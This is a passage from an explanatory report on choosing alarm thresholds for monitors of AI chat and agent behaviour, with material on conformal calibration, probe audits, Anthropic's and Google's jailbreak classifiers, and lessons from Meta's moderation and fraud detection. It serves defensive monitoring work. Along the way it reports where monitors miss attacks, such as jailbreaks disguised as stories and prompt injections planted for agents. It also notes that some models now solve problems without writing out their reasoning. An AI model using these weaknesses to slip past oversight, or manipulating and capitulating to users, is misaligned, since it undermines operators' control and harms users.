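Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes F1, which implicitly assumes a ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated probabilities, this threshold is half the highest achievable F1. If a monitor's best F1 is 0.40, the threshold is therefore 20%. By the cost rule, that is right only if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. With Munigety's costs, where the ratio is 119 to 1, the monitor should flag replies with a failure probability above 0.8%, so a 20% threshold would miss all those between 0.8% and 20%.

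The hidden cost ratio also depends on the monitor and the test set. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 50%, however harmful false alarms are. A weaker monitor has a lower best F1 and so a lower threshold. A useless monitor that gives every reply the same probability maximizes its F1 by flagging all of them. Lipton and colleagues show that whether a case is flagged can also depend on the other cases in its batch. A case with a 10% probability is flagged if it is the highest in the batch, but not if most of the others are at 50%, because the threshold is then about 33%.

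### Fixed capacity and fixed rates

If reviewers can read 100 conversations a day, the simplest policy is to give them the 100 with the highest scores. *Auditing the Judge* formalizes this rule, breaking ties at the cutoff randomly. The rule needs only a good ranking, not calibrated probabilities.

Calibration still helps in deciding whether 100 is the right number of conversations to review. If the hundredth-ranked conversation has a 5% chance of failure and the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.8%, adding reviewers would be worth the expense. If it has a 0.1% chance, the reviewers are reading too many conversations. The cutoff also changes with traffic, because 100 reviews cover a smaller share of conversations on a busy day.

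*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that conversations should be ranked for review by risk and also by how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and what the review would cost. For example, a conversation that is certain to contain an error may not be worth reviewing if the error has already reached the user and can't be undone. In tests with a 20% review budget, ranking by risk alone did nearly as well as the combined ranking on one of two measures. The combined ranking's advantage on the other measure depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

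A fixed false positive rate is easier to explain to users and product teams than a cost ratio, but the chosen rate may be more than the operator can afford. Setting the cost of false alarms equal to the savings from real ones gives the break-even rate:

f = rb × C_fn / [(1 − b) × C_fp].

With Munigety's costs, 76% recall and a 0.1% base rate, the break-even rate is 9%. Li and colleagues' monitor has a rate of 19%, well above break-even.

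*RESCUE* (2026) reports a similar problem with robots. One monitor counted the steps since a robot last made progress, with a threshold set to produce 5% false alarms. The actual rate was 7.25%, and the break-even rate was 1.01%. With a different model controlling the robot, the actual rate was 7.04% and the break-even rate was 0.45%.

### Conformal risk control

Testing many thresholds and keeping the one that gave 5% false alarms doesn't guarantee 5% on new conversations. Conformal risk control makes a small correction for this. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to whole conversations, so it already accounts for false alarms accumulating over turns. In terms of a risk score, the steps are:

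1. Collect n harmless conversations from the kind of traffic the monitor will watch.
2. Record the highest score in each conversation, since a single high-scoring turn triggers an alarm.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number k of conversations whose highest score exceeds it.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the tolerated rate.

Adding 1 to the numerator means counting the next conversation as a false alarm. With 199 harmless conversations and a tolerated rate of 5%, k can be at most 9, because (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) is 5%.

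The guarantee is that if many operators each collected 199 conversations and followed these steps, their false positive rates would average no more than 5%. But if no scores were tied, about 46% of those operators would have a true rate above 5%.

The high-probability version reduces this risk. In place of the fourth step, it computes an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate and uses the lowest threshold at which that bound is within the tolerated rate. At 95% confidence, an exact calculation allows 4 false alarms among the 199 conversations instead of 9. The bound that Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly stricter and allows 3. Because the threshold is higher, the monitor misses more failures.

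An operator can use the same method to limit missed failures instead. The calibration set then consists of failing conversations, and the operator chooses the highest threshold at which the corrected share of misses is acceptable. Even the average guarantee requires at least 19 labeled failures for a 5% miss rate, and reviewers may have to read thousands of live conversations to find that many. In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a low miss rate came with a high false positive rate.

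Schirmer and colleagues ran their multi-turn test on conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies. At each turn, Llama Guard scored the conversation so far. Both versions of the method kept false alarms within the tolerated rate, but recall stayed below 80%. Recall was close to 100% on single-turn conversations scored by a guard trained to detect harm token by token. Setting a threshold can limit false alarms from a weak monitor without improving its ability to separate failures from harmless cases.

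The "harmless" conversations in the multi-turn test were mostly failed attacks, so the results are weak evidence of the false positive rate on ordinary users. An operator would need to calibrate on its own traffic. Both guarantees also assume that future conversations come from the same distribution as the calibration set, which stops being true when the traffic changes.

### Testing the evidence at every turn

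A single threshold on the highest score ignores the rest of the sequence. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, instead compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

M(t) = probability of the scores if the run will fail / probability of the scores if it will succeed.

To estimate this ratio, M, the method trains a simple classifier for each step and divides the predicted odds of failure by the base-rate odds. Suppose 20% of runs fail, so the base-rate odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the classifier gives a 60% chance of failure after three steps, the predicted odds are 1.5 and M is 1.5 / 0.25, or 6. If the estimate later rises to 90%, M is 36.

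If the ratios were exact, the threshold for a tolerated false positive rate of 5% would be 1 / 0.05, or 20. In a successful run, M would then behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. The operator could therefore check M at every step without exceeding the tolerated rate.

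Because real ratios are only estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the highest M in each successful calibration run, with a high-probability guarantee like the one above. When Schirmer and colleagues tested the method without this correction on math solutions by a small model, it exceeded its tolerated rate at both 5% and 10%.

E-valuator also shows that calibrated probabilities do not automatically limit false alarms. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, an operator is willing to flag 1% of successful runs, and so flags every run whose chance of success is below 1%. Of 20,000 runs, 19,800 have a calibrated 0.5% chance of success and the other 200 have a 50% chance. The operator flags the whole first group, which contains 99 successes. The second group contains 100, so the operator has flagged 99 of the 199 successful runs, or about 50%.

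Repeated checks increase false alarms, because a successful run has many chances to cross the threshold even if the scores are calibrated at every step. When Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression and used the tolerated false alarm rate as the threshold, the actual rate often exceeded it.

The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a tolerated false positive rate of 40%.

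| Method | False positive rate | Failing runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score, tolerated rate as threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, high-probability threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator clearly uses more of the allowed false alarms than the raw score does with the same kind of threshold. Part of the difference may come from ties among the judge's stated ratings. A 40% false-alarm tolerance is far too high for most live chat services.

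It's unclear which approach gives earlier warnings. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator cut off failing math runs sooner than the alternatives, but Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds raised alarms earlier. The two groups used different models and measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, which can favor a monitor that catches only the obvious ones. Stopping early had a drawback in either case. On one set of math problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the right answers.

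### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

All of the high-probability methods require a minimum number of harmless cases. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among them. Suppose that a proportion α of all harmless cases would exceed some threshold. The chance that none of m independent cases exceeds it is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than α, this chance has to be 5% or less, so

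m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

| False positive rate to certify | Harmless cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases have to be independent, so 59 turns from a few conversations are not enough. If the operator uses only the minimum number of cases, one unusually high score determines the threshold, and the monitor may catch very little. With more cases, the operator can ignore a few of the highest scores and use a lower threshold.

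### Gao's audit

Gao's audit of October 2026 shows how these problems can occur in monitors that rank cases well. Gao tested probes on four prediction tasks, fixing each threshold in advance with 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within 5% or 10%, then applying it to separate test cases. Each pair in the table gives the false positive rate and the recall.

| What the probe predicts | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% setting | 10% setting |
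| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user's message is high-stakes | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| An agent will fail a browser task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

The probe had a higher AUROC on the first task than on the second but caught far fewer cases at the 5% setting. The first task had only 69 harmless cases, so Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. That threshold turned out to be stricter than necessary, with a false positive rate of 1%.

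The third task had enough calibration cases, but at the 10% setting the probe still had a false alarm rate of 18.7%. A text-based monitor and a combination of the two each had a rate of 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high. The two sets used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the guarantee.

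The probe mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught no failures at the 5% setting, was a secondary version for this third task. It averaged activations over the whole request instead of using the last token. At the 10% setting, it caught four of the 38 failures. The high AUROC contrasts with these low counts partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while Gao counted alarms over sets of ten attempts at the same task.

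A set counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts triggered an alarm, and as a catch if any of its failing attempts did, so the same set could count as both. Counting by set suits a system that may retry a task ten times, but it is a much harsher test than scoring single attempts. When Gao used only the first attempt and recalibrated, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 failures at the 5% setting with no false alarms. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38.

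The browser task had 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for Gao's procedure to produce a threshold even at the 10% setting. Without a threshold, it raised no alarms, so reporting a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

The overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between types of task. On the audit's third task, the text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but both of its false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%. An operator whose customers mostly used Slack would have had a much higher false positive rate than the average suggested.

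Choosing a probe by AUROC can also lead to worse alarms. For the refusal task, Gao trained a probe specifically to rank cases well at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the probe caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. However, Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

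Gao found that probes can still help: adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% on high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% on refusals. The audit has several limitations. The third task produced 38 failures, short of the 40 Gao had required in advance, and covered only one type of attack. Both agent tasks used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. Gao did not choose the four tasks at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often monitors fail in general. The audit also did not measure the costs of reviews or blocked actions, and none of the tasks involved capitulation, deception or manipulation as defined here.

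### What a report on a monitor should state

Gao proposes that every claim about an alarm specify eight things: the target, the information available, which cases count as the same, the timing, the unit, the comparison, the calibration and the cost. To let an operator judge a threshold, a report on a conversation monitor should state:

- the failure it predicts, what it reads, and whether the score arrives before the reply reaches the user;
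- whether each rate is per turn, per conversation or per set of attempts;
- the rule behind the threshold, including the costs, tolerated rate or review capacity;
- how many independent harmless and failing cases the developers used to set it, where those cases came from, and whether any related ones appear in the test set;
- the recall and false positive rate on the test set at that fixed threshold, with counts for important groups of users or tasks;
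- the expected precision at the base rate of live traffic;
- how a simpler monitor performs with the same information at the same point in the conversation;
- what happens after an alarm, and what a false one costs.

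## Responding to alarms: lessons from content moderation

An operator's response to an alarm determines how much harm a correct alarm prevents and how much a false one causes. The mildest response is to log the turn for later study. A second check takes some computing time, and handing the conversation to a stronger model takes more. OpenAI's 2025 post on sensitive conversations mentions rerouting some of them to safer models. A warning interrupts the user, and halting a reply withholds an answer the user may need. Human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger. The most severe response is to act against an account, which can cut people off from their work or lead to a police visit.

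Restricting or closing a user's account makes sense only when the score describes the user's behavior. If an assistant has capitulated to someone or manipulated them, closing that person's account would punish the victim. When the AI is at fault, the nearest equivalent is to remove an agent's permissions, such as the ability to make payments. Most of the evidence about responses to alarms comes from systems that score what people do, so it applies only indirectly to monitors of the AI's behavior.

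### Why each response needs its own threshold

The cost rule gives each response a different threshold, because responses differ in what a false alarm costs and in how much harm they prevent. Suppose a failure causes harm H, a response prevents a share e of it, and a false alarm costs c. At a failure probability of p, the response is better than doing nothing when

p > c / (c + eH).

The costs in this table are invented, with H = $100.

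| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented | Better than nothing above | Better than the row above it from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger model answers again | $0.10 | 30% | 0.3% | |
| Warning to the user | $1 | 40% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Halted reply | $10 | 90% | 10% | 15% |

The last column applies when several responses are available. Compared with the stronger model, a warning prevents an extra $10 of harm when the failure is real and costs an extra $0.90 when it isn't, so it becomes the better choice at a failure probability of 0.90 / 10.90, or 8.3%. An operator who compared warnings only with doing nothing would start issuing them at 2.4%, and would interrupt many people when a second answer from the stronger model would have been better.

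The share of harm prevented is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, replacing a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply only slightly improved its later replies. Halting a reply prevents the harm in that reply, but may do little to make later ones safer.

Forecasts and detections also suit different responses. An operator can switch the leap-year conversation to a stronger model at turn 5 because trouble seems likely, but there is no bad reply to halt until turn 6 or 7. Since forecasts of capitulation are weak more than a turn ahead, they should mostly trigger responses users would hardly notice.

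### A cheap score followed by a costlier check

A second check can make a severe response practical even when the first score has poor precision. Suppose 100 of 100,000 turns contain a failure. A first score that uses little compute, with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, flags 95 of the failures and 4,995 harmless turns, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A second check that uses more compute then runs on only those 5,090 turns. If it confirms 90% of the failures and 1% of the harmless turns, about 86 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, for a precision of 63%.

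In odds form, each check multiplies the odds of failure by its own recall divided by its own false positive rate:

final odds = (r₁ / f₁) × (r₂ / f₂) × b / (1 − b).

Here r₂ and f₂ are the rates for the second, more compute-intensive check on the exchanges that reach it. The final recall is r₁ × r₂, or 85.5%. The second check never receives the five failures that the first score missed, so the first score needs a low threshold. The resulting false alarms are tolerable because they only use computing time.

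Cunningham and colleagues built such a system to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores exchanges for misuse by the user, not for capitulation, deception or manipulation by the AI. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the classifier's, so a strongly positive value from the probe can still outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier.

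Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with three other designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five test questions.

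| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on every exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design needs about one-fortieth of the compute of a single classifier on every exchange. Part of that saving comes from a newer, better-optimized classifier rather than from using two checks. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer classifier. That would lower the single classifier's figure from 150 to 50, and running it on only 5.5% of traffic would lower the figure to 2.75, close to the reported 3.5. In the design with two language models, the smaller one used about 77% of the compute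 because it ran on every exchange. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute.

The evidence on accuracy is less decisive. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in an earlier publication. In their own comparison, however, the previous generation's rate was only 0.073%, and two of the other designs had lower rates than the final one. The low vulnerability count is also weak evidence of an improvement. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. However, in about 1,700 hours of trying, attackers found no single technique that worked on all eight test questions.

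The full system has no ordinary recall figure. The probe alone let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 saved jailbreak exchanges, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The full system's precision on live traffic is also unknown. The 0.05% of live traffic it refuses includes correct refusals, so it wrongly refuses at most 0.05%. But if only one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons help, at most 2% of the refusals can be correct.

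### Google's version

Kramár and colleagues also pair a probe with a language model, but their system sends Gemini only the uncertain cases and relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high. This avoids Gemini calls on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects false alarms that the probe scores very high. Anthropic's system, which gives every flagged exchange a second check, seems safer when an alarm halts a reply.

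Google has used this work to deploy probes in Gemini products. The research covers only prompts about hacking, so it again measures the user's behavior. Pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash alone. The probe and Flash have noticeably different weaknesses.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
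| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Wrongly flagged | 11% | 20% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | Missed | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Missed | 42% | 21% |

A service used mainly by programmers would have a false positive rate near that in the first row, while one used by security professionals would have a rate closer to those in the second and third. An operator who tested the probe only on coding requests could therefore underestimate interruptions to security staff by a factor of ten or more.

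Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss still counts for more than a single false alarm under this weighting. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a miss counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is, it counts about 10,000 times as much.

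### When both checks make the same mistakes

The 63% precision in the earlier example assumed that the second, more compute-intensive check was as accurate on exchanges the first score had flagged as on any others. That is optimistic, because both may wrongly flag the same crime novel. Suppose the second check would wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless exchanges if it read them all. Precision then depends on how many of those 999 the first score has also flagged.

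| Share of the check's false alarms that the cheap score also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (unrelated mistakes) | 50 | 63% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |
| 100% | 999 | 8% |

In the last row, the two checks together are no more precise than the slower one would be alone on all 100,000 exchanges. The fast score still saves computing time, but it no longer removes any of the slower check's false alarms. Requiring two detectors that read the same input to agree didn't help Raghav either.

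Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's and a text classifier's scores for jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either could alone, while averaging two text classifiers' scores helped only a little. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did, an error that a different second check can correct.

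An operator without access to activations can still get a different view of the conversation. For a suspected capitulation, a program could ask the original question again in a fresh conversation with no pressure. If the model gives its original answer, the pressure probably caused the change. But the fresh conversation leaves out any good reason the user gave for the change, so a judge should still look for new evidence in the user's messages. For suspected manipulation, the second check should cover the customer's disclosure and the operator's instructions as well as the reply.

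Reading the model's written reasoning may become less useful as a second check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals. A judge that looks for dishonest intentions in the written reasoning could find none and dismiss a correct alarm from a probe.

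Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These monitors check for misbehavior by the AI itself, which makes them more relevant here than the weapons classifiers. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. For now, an alarm from such a monitor is better grounds for a second check or human review than for a severe automatic response.

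### Meta's higher thresholds

Social media companies have much more experience with false alarms, although their systems score what people post. The best-documented change to alarm thresholds began at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of pieces of content every day, and an estimated one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That implies a precision of 80 to 90%, excluding large-scale spam removals.

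In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for someone to report a post. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta also turned off some of its least accurate systems, gave other classifiers more signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

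Meta reported that it had cut its mistakes in the United States in half by the end of March 2025, but it could have done this by removing fewer posts, without making more accurate decisions. If 15% of removals are wrong, a company that removes five million posts instead of ten million makes 750,000 mistakes instead of 1.5 million. Social Media Today made this objection at the time. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action on bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million pieces of content.

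Later precision figures partly address the objection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026 the averages were about 91% and 92%, respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are probably better than the 80 to 90% of late 2024, but Meta doesn't say whether it measured precision the same way then.

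The third-quarter figures also illustrate the base-rate problem. Meta removed less than 1% of all content and mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but about one removal in ten was a mistake.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how often complaints lead to reversals, but this rate can be far from the error rate. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals and 100 are wrong. If 60 people appeal and the platform restores 30 posts, it has reversed half of the appealed decisions and 3% of all removals, while the true error rate is 10%. Meta reported that both appeals and restored content fell in early 2025, which would happen if its decisions improved or if it removed less content.

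### The harm that higher thresholds let through

The case against Meta's change is that people saw more abuse. Meta tracks this with prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Between the end of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content. Meta calls both increases small, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives them more weight. In relative terms, they are roughly 15% and 40%.

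It's hard to say how much of this the thresholds caused, because Meta changed several things at once and reported no comparison group. Meta attributes the rise in bullying to a spike in March, and the rise in violent content partly to more sharing and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. Violent content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the level of early 2025, but Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events.

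Measurement problems could hide harm as well as exaggerate it. SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that Meta's new policies changed how the company assesses and reports violations such as hate speech, so stable prevalence may not mean users' experience stayed the same. If a company stops counting some insults as hate speech, measured prevalence can fall while people see more of those insults. Later in 2025, Meta said that changes in reviewer training had largely caused an apparent rise in several kinds of violation. An operator who raises a threshold should therefore keep the definition of failure fixed and have reviewers apply it to random samples from before and after the change.

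The most alarming prediction has not clearly come true. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. Removals fell sharply but did not stop. The decline is large enough, though, that Meta probably reduced recall when it raised precision. Proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20%, as Social Media Today pointed out, so Meta relied more on people reporting abuse they saw.

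A chatbot operator can rely less on user reports than a social media platform can. A bullying post may have thousands of readers who can report it, but a chatbot's manipulative reply usually has only one, who may not recognize the manipulation. Raising the threshold and waiting for complaints would therefore work particularly badly for the failures discussed here.

### Errors that fall on some groups

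Precision can be 91% overall but much lower for a particular group. If 5% of removals concern one community and half of those are wrong, a precision of about 93% on the rest still gives an average of 91%. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission of mistakes but cited reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, not only for prominent topics in US politics.

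A conversation monitor can show similar gaps across languages and dialects. A monitor that associates blunt wording with pressure may flag people whose dialect or second language makes them sound blunt, even when they are politely correcting an error. The operator should measure the false positive rate separately for major languages and dialects, using reviewers who speak them. Raising a single threshold until the worst-affected group has few false alarms would lower recall for everyone, so it is usually best to try better training examples first.

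### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

A miss can do far more harm than anything in these tables. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police. OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June for possibly furthering violence, and the company had banned it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not refer the account to police. OpenAI said it had considered a referral but decided the activity did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

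The monitor in this case scored the user's behavior and raised an alarm, but the choice of response failed. OpenAI had one threshold for closing an account and a higher one for calling the police, and the case fell between them. Closing the account stopped the person from using it but did nothing about a danger outside the chat.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a person might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. In September, the provincial government sued OpenAI, claiming that one telephone call to the police could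 have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

That may be true of this account, but it can't determine the threshold for all accounts. Suppose new criteria led to 5,000 referrals a year, one of them about a person who would otherwise carry out an attack. If police could always prevent it, the policy would be worthwhile so long as an attack did more than 4,999 times the harm of a needless referral. An attack that killed eight people could easily do that much harm. The policy is harder to justify if police can rarely act on a vague message, or if the number of referrals keeps them from following up on the serious ones.

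Needless referrals also do harm, because they give police access to private conversations. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada questions how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts. An intermediate response, such as prompt review by someone trained in threat assessment, could reduce both needless referrals and missed threats. OpenAI says mental health and behavioral experts now help it assess difficult cases.

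### What false alarms cost in a chat

False alarms add up even if a monitor halts only 0.05% of harmless replies, the total refusal rate in Anthropic's shadow test. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 messages a day would have a 26% chance of at least one needless halt in a month. The halts would mostly fall on people whose ordinary work resembles what the monitor is meant to catch, such as novelists or chemistry teachers, and they may well move to another service.

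A false warning about the AI's behavior can make users doubt a correct answer. At turn 4 of the leap-year conversation, the assistant was still giving the right answer, and a notice that it might be unreliable would have encouraged the user to trust the wrong one. A deception alarm beside a true but unwelcome medical statement could have the same effect. When an alarm is uncertain, it is usually better to have a stronger model check the answer in the background and to warn the user only if it finds an error.

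When a person reviews a conversation, the check intrudes on the user's privacy even if the user never sees it happen. Users notice when a reply is halted and can complain, but they may never learn that an employee has read their conversation about an illness or a marriage. False alarms that lead to human review therefore produce few complaints, and an operator could wrongly conclude that the alarms are accurate. The operator can limit the harm by removing names, showing reviewers only the turns they need, and recording who read what. Reviewers still need enough of the conversation to judge it, and to judge whether the assistant capitulated, they need to see its original answer.

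Human review is also a poor second check on everything flagged by a score that takes little compute, because the workload is too large. At Anthropic's rates, a service with a million exchanges a day would escalate 55,000 and halt 500. At two minutes each, reviewing the escalated exchanges would take about 1,800 hours a day, and reviewing the halted ones would take about 17. Meta uses language models to remove content from its review queues when the models predict with high confidence that it breaks no rule, which leaves reviewers more time for likely violations.

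False alarms also tire reviewers, and accuracy figures can hide the effect. If 2% of alarms are real, a reviewer who dismisses every case without reading it will be right 98% of the time. The operator can test for this by mixing known failures into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60% and the monitor has 80% recall, together they find only 48% of failures. Raising the monitor's threshold lowers its recall, but the team can still find more failures if shorter queues make reviewers more careful.

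## Keeping scores accurate after launch: lessons from fraud detection

A threshold that suits a monitor at launch can be wrong a few months later, because users change what they ask and developers update both the AI and the monitor. Card companies have the same problem with fraud scores. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how a fraud-scoring system works. When someone tries to pay, software checks the PIN, balance and spending limit, and simple rules block the most obvious frauds. For online payments, the first checks must finish within a few milliseconds. The system authorizes the remaining payments, compares each one with the cardholder's past spending and gives it a fraud score. Investigators then call the holders of the riskiest cards and block any card with a confirmed fraud.

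Investigators can check only a few cards a day. The company learns of other frauds when cardholders dispute a charge, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, the system records it as genuine.

### What investigators' labels add

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of retraining a fraud classifier, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The researchers replayed the payments day by day, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week later. The table shows averages for the larger of their two datasets.

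| Labels used for training | Flagged payments that were fraud | Flagged cards with fraud | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators' and late labels, in separate classifiers | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and late labels, in one classifier | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
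| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The best system trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the labels that arrived late, then averaged their probabilities. Training a single classifier on all the labels worked much worse, probably because the late labels vastly outnumbered the investigators'.

Choosing by AUROC would have led to the wrong system. The classifier with every recent label had the highest AUROC, but it found fewer fraudulent cards than the one trained only on investigators' cases, which had the lowest. (The comparison isn't quite even, since the first used seven days of labels and the second used fifteen.) Investigators see only the top of the list, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend measuring precision there:

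precision at k = real failures among the k highest-scoring cases / k.

The choice of unit matters as much in fraud detection as it does for conversations. The best system was correct for 77% of the payments it flagged but only 37% of the cards, because a thief often uses the same card several times.

Precision at k also depends on how many failures there are to find. If 50 cards are fraudulent in a day and the system finds 40 of them in 100 checks, its precision is 40%, and the highest it could have reached is 50%. The classifiers were most precise in February 2015, when the number of fraudulent cards peaked. If a monitor's precision falls, its operator should check whether failures have become rarer before concluding that the monitor has got worse.

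Fraud changed over time, but never retraining a classifier lowered its precision by only a few percentage points. With labels delayed by 15 days, a classifier that was never retrained found fraud on 23% of the cards it flagged, compared with 24% for one retrained daily on the late labels. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 20% and 24%. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.) Adding a classifier trained on investigators' labels raised precision to 38% in both datasets. An operator may therefore gain more by collecting fresh labels from reviewers than by retraining often on old ones.

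### Late, selective and missing labels

Delayed labels reduce precision even when they are correct. In the table, precision by card was 30% with complete labels from the past week and 25% with complete labels at least a week old.

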